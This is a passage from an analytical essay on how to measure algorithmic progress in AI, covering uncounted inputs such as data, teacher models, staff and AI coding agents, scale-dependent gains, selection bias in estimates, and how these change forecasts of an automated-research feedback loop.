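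Counting only a laboratory's own employees can distort comparisons between laboratories. Suppose two laboratories make the same progress, but one employs 120 people, 20 of whom maintain its training framework, while the other uses a free framework and employs 100. The second will look 20% more productive. If the first then switches to the free framework and cuts those 20 jobs, its measured productivity will see a one-time rise of 20%. An account of the whole industry should include the work of the people who maintain the free framework, whoever employs them.

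Spending on paid tools is easier to count but small compared with spending on hardware. In a preliminary paper, *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate that suppliers of software for building, tracking and evaluating models earned $6.4 billion worldwide in 2025, against about $180 billion for AI chips. They think much of the spending on these tools qualifies as investment, although statisticians rarely identify it as such. The estimate doesn't cover tools that laboratories make for themselves.

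### What staff cost

Engineers' pay matters more than these purchases. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that research and development staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Those figures include company shares as well as salaries. They cover everyone who worked on the models, so they don't show how much went to infrastructure work.

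More recent accounts are less detailed. In the Anthropic figures that Reuters reported, salaries, data and everything else besides compute and infrastructure came to 42% of operating expenses in 2025. Some of those salaries went to people who don't develop models. Staff probably made up a smaller share of Anthropic's costs than of the costs Cottier and colleagues estimated, but the two totals cover different things.

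When engineers make up a third or more of staff, it is risky to leave them out of research effort and important to know how much of their work AI now does.

### AI agents as engineers

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Outsiders can't check either figure, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26%.

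Headcounts leave out all of this work. If a laboratory doubles its staff and AI agents add half as much work as the enlarged staff does, research effort triples. An analyst who counts only people will conclude that it doubled, and will overestimate research productivity by half. It is difficult to work out how much the agents add.

The share of code that AI agents write is a poor guide to how much they increase output. If Anthropic's staff had continued to write as much code as before, a share of 80% would mean five times as much code. But agents may mostly write code that people would otherwise have written. A study of 160,000 GitHub developers, summarized in *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. If people had written as much code as before, that would mean about 41% more code, but the study found that AI had raised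 developers' code contributions by only 3.6%.

The amount of code is also a poor measure of what developers accomplish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares over 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows developers' activity after they adopted all three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

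| Measure | Level relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Requests to merge code | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so more of one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple case where code and human review have equal weight, this elasticity implies that doubling the code raises output by 21%. Without more review, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%.

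These results may not apply to AI laboratories. The study used mostly public projects and couldn't measure the quality of the software directly. It also left out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most training infrastructure. A laboratory can benefit from a faster kernel or a better experiment without releasing anything, so a count of releases could miss much of what the agents contribute.

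The estimated change in research productivity still depends heavily on how the tools' contribution is measured. In the estimates that Tadepalli used, software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold. If a laboratory with those growth rates adopted all these tools in a single year, measuring their contribution by releases would imply that research effort grew 3.1-fold and research productivity fell by a fifth. Using commits would imply that effort grew 6.7-fold and productivity fell by 63%. Using lines of code would imply that effort grew about 42-fold and productivity fell by 94%.

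An analyst could instead count the computing that agents use, as Cunningham and colleagues do when they include computing for AI systems in research effort. One advantage of this measure is that laboratories pay for the computing. But a newer model may do more work with the same amount, so the analyst needs to adjust for quality. The analyst must also avoid counting the agents' work twice, once as computing and again as an equivalent number of engineers.

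## How much of the residual uncounted inputs could explain

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data explains most of the residual, which is the boldest claim made for an uncounted input. The main rival explanation is that estimates wrongly assume a better method saves the same factor of compute at every budget. If some methods save a larger factor at larger budgets, the residual will grow as budgets grow, even without new inventions or uncounted inputs. Two such methods could account for about 70% of the residual up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, but that figure is extrapolated from small experiments to budgets tens of thousands of times larger.

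### Gains that grow with compute

Suppose a new network design has a scale-dependent gain, cutting the compute needed by a factor of 10 at a budget of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 100 at 10²³. A laboratory adopts it and changes nothing else for five years, while its budget rises from 10²⁰ to 10²³ operations. Its efficiency advantage over the old design grows tenfold, or about 1.6× a year, entirely because of the added compute. Someone who compares its models with the old design may wrongly conclude that the laboratory kept finding better methods.

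The measured rate also depends on the choice of baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, considers a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to older LSTM networks, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, over which their advantage stays at 2×.

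In the usual model, capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative in which raising A helps only while A is smaller than T, so a fixed compute budget caps capability at T². They also point out that causation may run the other way, with developers finding methods that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing.

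### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated in 2024. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one. The largest saving, 1.87×, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer of the network instead of after it. A newer optimizer saved 1.67×, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44×, and a newer activation function 1.17×. The learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

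All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, saved only 7.9× at this scale. Multiplying this by rough figures from other studies for mixtures of experts (2×), data (3×) and tokenizers (1.6×) gives about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

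C is training compute, 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a transformer with components from about 2017, and 0.093 for a modern one. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33, to match the 2017-era transformer trained with C operations. The transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.33, so it slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

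Part of this growth is visible within the experiments. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 budgets gives about 77×. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60× for the same change from LSTM to transformer, and another study estimated 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ operations, so the extrapolation looks reasonable up to 2017 budgets.

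The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide a budget between parameters and text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, their formulas give these recommendations:

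| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | about 50 billion | about 43 billion |
| Chinchilla | about 6 billion | about 370 billion |

Switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². The same formula gives a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴. The Chinchilla rule is free to adopt, but it requires almost nine times as much text at the 2023 budget, so a laboratory short of text would have gained less. The estimate also assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the laboratory knows whether they did.

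| Change | Saving at the 2023 budget | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. An earlier version of the paper, which Tadepalli used, gave a higher total of 6,930×.

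Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from that earlier version to compare efficiency gains under growing and constant compute budgets. With growing budgets, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen 155-fold, almost entirely because of the switch to transformers.

### From 10¹⁷ operations to 10²²

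The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter. By the usual rule, training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The team extrapolated to a budget about 65,000 times as large.

A small error in the exponents has a large effect over such a wide range of compute. When the team kept the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations and made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The statistical fits are tight, but they don't show how much the exponents depend on choices such as the text and tokenizer. DeepMind's researchers used a different text and tokenizer and got an exponent of 0.154 for transformers.

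LSTMs may also have been tuned less carefully than transformers, since there is little published work on how to scale them. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought a simple optimizer was much worse than a newer one for training transformers, until a recent study found settings that removed most of the difference.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, adds that scale-dependence may vary with scale, in which case a straight line fitted to small models is weak evidence about large ones. Another study found that transformers scale better than LSTMs at modelling speech, but several others found that changes of architecture or optimizer hardly affect the exponent. The experiments are good evidence that the advantage of transformers grows with compute, but they don't establish how large it became.

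### A gap of 6.5×

Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a gap of about 6.5×. Gundlach and colleagues excluded two figures from other studies from their total, up to 3× for better data and 1.68× for better tokenizers, because they considered them too uncertain. Together, these multiply to up to about 5×, which would reduce the gap to about 1.3×.

If this is right, Millidge's claim is wrong for the period it covers. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 6.5 is 19% of a factor of 22,000, so uncounted data could not have produced most of the gain even if it accounted for the entire gap. A threefold gain from data would be 11% of the total.

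The near match is suggestive, but several other numbers would have been just as defensible. The 3× for data is how much most historical web datasets differed from one another in experiments by Li and colleagues. They claimed about 10× for their own dataset, and Patel and Han measured 12× for newer text in small models. With 10× for data, the reconstruction would be about 56,000×, well above the figure it is meant to explain. The 1.68× for tokenizers measures how much a poorly chosen tokenizer can add to the cost of training, not how much tokenizers improved over the period.

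Mixtures of experts could close the gap without any contribution from data. Gundlach and colleagues treat the saving from mixtures of experts as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² operations in one and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other. Using 7× would raise the reconstruction to about 11,800× and shrink the gap to 1.9×, while using 20× would close it.

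The starting year matters too, as it did for Jorgenson and Griliches. The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation for 2014 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as the gain since 2012. At their quoted rate of 2.83× a year, the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 would give a gain of about 93,000× and a gap of 28×.

The uncertainty about exponents is larger still. At the low end of the sensitivity test, 485×, the gap would be 45×, or 38% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and at the high end there would be no gap. The factors the reconstruction omits, of which uncounted inputs are only a part, could therefore have contributed between 0% and 38% of the gain on that scale.

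These calculations stop in 2023 and leave out post-training, where developers use most of their paid human work. Both explanations can also apply to the same gain. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the task, so Forethought thinks it probably works better in larger models, although the evidence isn't conclusive. If so, a laboratory that both buys training tasks and enlarges its models gets a gain that neither would produce alone.

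### Savings that overlap

Multiplying 3× by 1.68× assumes that the two savings are independent. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption for their own components. They built an early-style transformer by reverting the activation function, the rescaling step, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule together. Measured one at a time, the four savings multiply to 3.55×, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the early-style one. For all the changes since the LSTM, the product was 21.7×, while the measured saving was 7.9×.

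Their explanation is that components work well with others of the same period. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, replacing one part of a modern transformer with an older part does more damage than replacing all the parts together.

The size of the overlap is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because the combined figures come from fitted curves. Individual training runs give a saving of 2.7× instead of 1.33× for the changes since the early transformer, and 5.9× instead of 7.9× for the changes since the LSTM. In both cases, the measured saving is still below the product.

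The 5× from data and tokenizers would shrink to about 1.8× if they overlapped with the other changes as much as those changes overlapped with one another. No experiment has tested that combination, though Patel and Han found a similar shortfall when they combined new text with new training recipes.

### Better laboratories and bigger datasets

The 22,000× figure comes from a statistical fit that assumes every laboratory is equally efficient at any given date. Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this assumption can badly bias the estimate, because laboratories choose how much compute and text to use after seeing how well their methods work.

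To keep the argument simple, Whitfill considers only the part of the loss that depends on text:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − γ (Y − Y₀) − β ε

L is the loss, D the number of training tokens, Y the year and B a constant. The term ε is a laboratory's unobserved advantage over others at the same date, which includes both better methods and uncounted inputs such as cleaner text. The estimated rate of progress is γ / β, the improvement that comes with time divided by the improvement that comes with more text.

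If better laboratories also train on more text, the fit attributes some of the effect of their skill to the text, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. This could happen because companies that are good at collecting text tend to be good at other things. But a laboratory with better methods might also beat its competitors with a modest dataset and have no reason to collect more. The fit would then underestimate β and overestimate the rate of progress. The same reasoning applies to compute.

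Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between a laboratory's advantage and its amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of text while keeping the method fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap implies that the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce 2.7× a year to 1.1×, and the total from 22,000× to about 3×.

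A correction this large is hard to believe. Modern transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs even in tiny models, and in Patel and Han's experiment, newer recipes and text together saved about 15× over just six years. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. For instance, errors in the recorded amount of text would push the estimate of β towards zero and raise the measured rate of progress. Ho nevertheless called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

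Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign methods or compute at random, or looking for events that changed laboratories' compute without affecting their methods. Estimating a separate efficiency level for each developer is another partial remedy.

### What a developer's advantage consists of

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson do this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected results for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then split each model's score, expressed as log-odds, into four parts:

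log-odds of the score = 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so dividing any other effect on the log-odds by 0.79 converts it to powers of ten of compute. The effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, was 0.69 relative to the first period. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

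The paper calls this 7.5× shared algorithmic progress, but it didn't accumulate steadily. It was already that large in the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and didn't grow afterwards. Among the 122 models from major developers, the corresponding figure is only about 2.2×, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

Differences between developers were larger. Nvidia's models performed as well as small developers' models trained with 61 times as much compute. Microsoft's advantage was almost the same, but DeepSeek's was only 2.3×. Mertens and colleagues treat these effects as evidence of proprietary technology, or "secret sauce", which they define to include fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and good engineering. A competitor who learned a fine-tuning strategy could copy it almost for free, but would have to pay for the datasets and teacher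 models.

The compute counts also leave out teacher models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model that completed the 50-fold fall in the compute needed to score about 17%, by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. Some of Nvidia's apparent efficiency therefore comes from the uncounted compute used for the larger model.

Models from the same developer differed in efficiency almost as much as developers did. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the ratio was 186. A secret method that a company can apply to all its models can't explain differences of this size among them. Specialization, fine-tuning, luck and errors in the data are more likely causes. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the scores, 770 entries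 trace back to 211 base models, so many are variants of the same one. When the researchers couldn't find out how much text a developer had used for fine-tuning, they counted only the base model's training text. In those cases, paid work on a variant raises its score without raising any recorded input.

Compute mattered most for the best models. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, the top models of the first and last periods, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7 and the developer effect by 0.3, while the model effect lowered them by 1.3. Part of that negative effect may be measurement error. The study used an outside guess of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5, eight times the figure Mohri and colleagues give for the largest initial runs. If the true figure was 5 × 10²⁶, compute contributed about 2.2, and the model effect was much closer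 to zero. When the researchers left out all such guesses, scaling was still the main cause of progress at the frontier.

The study also offers a weak test of scale-dependence. If new methods had helped large models more than small ones, the effect of compute should have risen from one period to the next. The estimates rose by 25% between the first and last periods, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out either no change or a much larger one. The test also can't detect the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified, because the data begin after developers had adopted transformers and DeepMind had published the Chinchilla rule.

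### The inputs side by side

The ranges in the table can't be added together because some are yearly rates, some are one-time savings and some are prices, and they come from different models and tests. Several inputs also overlap, so subtracting each in full would remove the same gain more than once. "Raises" means that omitting or mismeasuring the input makes the residual too high.

| Input | Direction of bias | Best evidence | Range, if any | Risk of double counting |
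|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better selection of free text | Raises software progress if one wants the effect of training methods alone; otherwise a genuine gain | Patel and Han, small models | 12× over six years; at most 3× in Gundlach and colleagues | High: the gain overlaps with new recipes |
| Purchased text | Raises software progress while purchases grow | No experiment that isolates it | Unknown | High: better filters may produce part of the gain |
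| Teacher models and machine-written text | Raises software progress | DistilBERT, as reported by Epoch AI | 33× if the teacher is free, none if one student bears its full cost | High: several students share a teacher, and its text also counts as better data |
| Hardware utilization | Raises software progress if utilization improves and the estimate uses chip time or money | Epoch AI's figures for 22 models | About 1.1× a year | High if the estimate already counts operations |
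| Compute for reinforcement learning | Raises software progress where the scores reflect post-training | Reflection's Beam | About twice the chip time of the initial run, for one model | Medium: the same gain depends on purchased tasks |
| Human feedback and expert-written tasks | Raises software progress | OpenAI's WebGPT, a single task | Relative elasticity of about 1.2 there; perhaps 0.1 if spending is a good guide | Medium: overlaps with reinforcement learning and purchased text |
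| Evaluation tools | Raises research productivity while spending on them grows | Magnusson and colleagues | Right choice of text in 80% of pairs with 2% of the compute; cost of tests unknown | Medium: the same tasks can also train models |
| Engineering and training software | Lowers research productivity while a laboratory builds the software, raises it later | METR, on the NanoGPT speedrun | Very roughly $2,500 of labour per 1% improvement | High: headcounts may already include the engineers |
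| Work by AI agents | Raises research productivity | Demirer and colleagues, mostly public projects | From 1.3× (releases) to 17.3× (lines of code) | High: it can enter both as computing and as extra engineers |

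## What a smaller residual means for research productivity

If AI systems take over AI research, better software could supply more or better automated researchers, who would then improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends partly on how much software progress a given amount of research effort produces. Published estimates of that return lie on both sides of the value that separates speeding up from slowing down, so a moderate correction for uncounted inputs can reverse the prediction. But automated researchers could produce some of those inputs themselves, and subtracting those would be a mistake.

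### The return to research effort

The return to research, r, relates software efficiency to cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far and not just this year's. If doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, the return is r. With a return of 1, doubling the effort doubles efficiency, and with a return of 2 it quadruples it. One can calculate r from yearly growth factors:

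r = ln(growth of software efficiency) / ln(growth of cumulative effort)

If efficiency grows 3× a year and cumulative effort grows 2.5×, r is the ratio of their logarithms, 1.10 / 0.92, or about 1.2. If uncounted inputs, such as purchased text, contributed a factor of 1.6 to the yearly efficiency gain, research contributed only 3 / 1.6, or about 1.9×, and r falls to about 0.7.

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research the AI does. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the previous one, but the AI now works 2^r times as fast, where r is the return. The time needed therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1−r) with each doubling, so successive doublings take less time if r is above 1 and more time if it is below 1.

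| Doubling of cumulative effort | Months needed if r = 1.2 | Months needed if r = 1 | Months needed if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.4 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 9.1 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 12 | 22.4 |

With a return of 1.2, the time each doubling takes shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, though in reality some other limit would be reached first. With a return of 0.7, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

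The threshold of 1 depends on the assumption that doubling efficiency doubles research. Anson Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter that running more AI researchers on the same chips requires more efficient inference, while the usual estimates measure training efficiency.

### Errors in measuring effort

Mistakes in the effort figure can change r as much as uncounted inputs do. If the 2.5× in the example covers only staff, adding the computing for experiments and AI agents could give any of the growth rates in the table.

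| True growth of cumulative effort | r if research produced the whole 3× | r if uncounted inputs supplied 1.6× |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 2.5× | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3.5× | 0.9 | 0.5 |

AI agents are the fastest-growing part of research effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on such agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August. At that rate, spending would come to $150,000 per researcher over 250 working days.

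Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless assume that effort only tripled each year, because they use an estimate of software progress from 2024 and agents probably still account for a small share of research spending. But even a small share can matter at these growth rates. Suppose staff and experimental computing triple in a year while computing for agents grows 100-fold, and agents account for an average of 5% of spending. Total effort grows 3.6×, and with software progress of 3×, the return falls from 1 to 0.86.

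This method also requires fairly steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues derive the ratio for a laboratory whose software efficiency improves at a constant rate, and warn that it may fail if AI research accelerates. An analyst who combines software progress from one period with effort growth from another can get almost any answer.

Some research effort isn't meant to improve efficiency. About 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Counting such work as research input makes little difference to r unless its share changes a lot.

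### Faster progress and bigger budgets

Ho argues that earlier analyses of the return underestimated software progress, assuming 3× a year where he guesses 10×. He expects the correction to raise estimates of r several-fold, but because r depends on the logarithm of the rate, going from 3× to 10× only about doubles it, from 1.2 to 2.5 in the example. Ho also isn't sure that progress was this fast before the recent growth in post-training. If the faster rate is new, it should be compared with recent growth in effort, which agents have probably raised too.

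Scale-dependent gains lower the return, because part of the measured progress came from larger training budgets rather than from research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training methods improved by 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. If cumulative effort grew 2.5× a year, r would be about 0.4 using the first figure and 1 using the second. A forecaster needs the rate of improvement at today's large budgets if those budgets stopped growing, which neither figure quite measures.

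After his review, Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before. He expects limits on training compute to slow automated research, but not necessarily to prevent very fast progress. He still sees about a 15% chance that software efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in a year. One reason to doubt that compute will hold back progress is that the limit may apply less to gains from data. He suggests that AI systems might set off an explosion just by building better training environments, though he doesn't know how far this could go.

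### What automated researchers could supply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that many past improvements in training text look like work that automated researchers could do by experiment. They could filter the text one way, train a model on it, measure the result and try again. If so, progress that came from better text might speed up once AI does the research, and subtracting that progress would be wrong.

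In the earlier example, suppose the factor of 1.6 came from people who selected and cleaned text, and that AI could do this work. The work then belongs in research effort. If it grew 2.5× a year like the rest, total effort still grew 2.5× a year, and r stays at 1.2. If the same factor came from text that a laboratory can only buy, r is 0.7. The correction therefore depends more on whether AI could supply more of the input without a bigger budget than on whether the gain came from data or algorithms.

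Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. An input that only people or money can provide would stop growing under those conditions, and so would its contribution to progress.

The table gives a rough division of the inputs on this basis.

| Input | What automated researchers could do | What would stay scarce |
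|---|---|---|
| Selection of existing text | Design filters and test them in small models | Chips for the tests, and unused text |
| Machine-written text | Write it and check much of it | Chips, and reliable checks where answers are disputed |
| Training environments | Build the software, tasks and graders | Records of how people do the work, and expert checks |
| Expert judgement | Imitate judgements already on record | Experts in fields with few records |
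| Training software | Write and tune it | Large clusters to test it on |
| New facts about the world | Plan studies and analyse the results | Time, equipment and people to take part |
| Training and experimental compute | Use it more efficiently | Chips and electricity |

Even the inputs that AI could supply have limits. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering text for pre-training gives a one-time boost, but developers may be able to keep expanding the supply of post-training data, partly through automation.

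A step that AI can't improve may limit the total gain from improving the others. Suppose two necessary processes each take half of a model's training compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, a saving of 1.8×. However efficient that process becomes, the saving can't reach 2× unless the other one improves too.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can only reach the low branches speeds up the harvest at first, but people still have to pick the rest. If the agent is limited in the same way, an early burst of improvements to filters or training code would be a poor guide to how long the acceleration can last.

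Even if some inputs stay scarce, AI progress could still accelerate through sales. A better model can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, expert work and text to improve the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model, but they expect it to be slower than the software loop and don't estimate its strength. The loop also depends on investors, who currently provide much of the laboratories' budgets. If every laboratory wants the same few specialists, part of the extra money will raise their pay rather than buy more work.

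### How strong the loop is at present

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the threshold of r = 1 doesn't apply today. For the present situation, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

strength of the loop = return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better software

Software progress becomes self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where a 2.7-fold rise in training compute adds about 6.5 points. They assume that a 2.7-fold rise in software efficiency adds the same number of points, which would be wrong if software gains depend on scale. With a return of 1, each additional point would have to raise research effort by about 15% to reach that threshold.

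They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic staff surveyed for a 2026 system card reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56.

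The next table shows how corrections for uncounted inputs change this figure, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Software progress per year | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3×, all from research | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 3×, of which 1.6× from purchased inputs | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 10×, all from research | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 10×, of which 1.6× from purchased inputs | 1.7 | 0.94 |

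At 3× a year, the loop is too weak with or without the correction. At Ho's 10×, it is strong enough only if purchased inputs contributed little.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would halve every figure in the last column, putting them all below 1. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think each new point of capability now adds more to research than it used to. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

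### Why fast progress is weak evidence

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows why the speed of progress can be a misleading sign of whether AI improvements are feeding further improvements. Its model compares how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, the effects of the improvement grow from one generation of AI models to the next. In the simplest version of the model, more staff or computing speeds up progress without changing the ratio. A laboratory can therefore progress quickly with a ratio below 1, and a laboratory whose ratio has just passed 1 may show no visible change.

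The ratio for the whole industry can be higher than for any one laboratory. Suppose two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Together they have a ratio of 1.1, and their improvements reinforce one another. Other laboratories can benefit from a published filter but usually not from a purchased dataset, which is another reason to separate the two when estimating the return.

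Scarce inputs can also slow a loop whose ratio is above 1. With a ratio of 1.2 and a new generation every three months, the effect of a small improvement can grow at most 2.1-fold (1.2⁴) in a year. If waiting for expert-written tasks lengthens the cycle to six months, the limit falls to 1.4-fold (1.2²).

### Has AI already sped up research at Anthropic?

In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI, and that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate progress before it could do all the research. METR also found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its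 small sample and the framing of its questions.

Anthropic has since proposed more regular reporting. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. The computing breakdown could help outsiders estimate research effort, but not how much of a new model's improvement came from purchased data.

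Outside evaluators have now looked at Anthropic's internal evidence. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The same day, AP (2026) reported that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

A doubling of the pace doesn't show that AI caused it, or that the return to research rose. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure nearly quadrupled from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, although part of that spending went to serving customers. An analyst would need to separate the effect of extra computing, staff and data on the pace from the effect of AI's work.

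METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.
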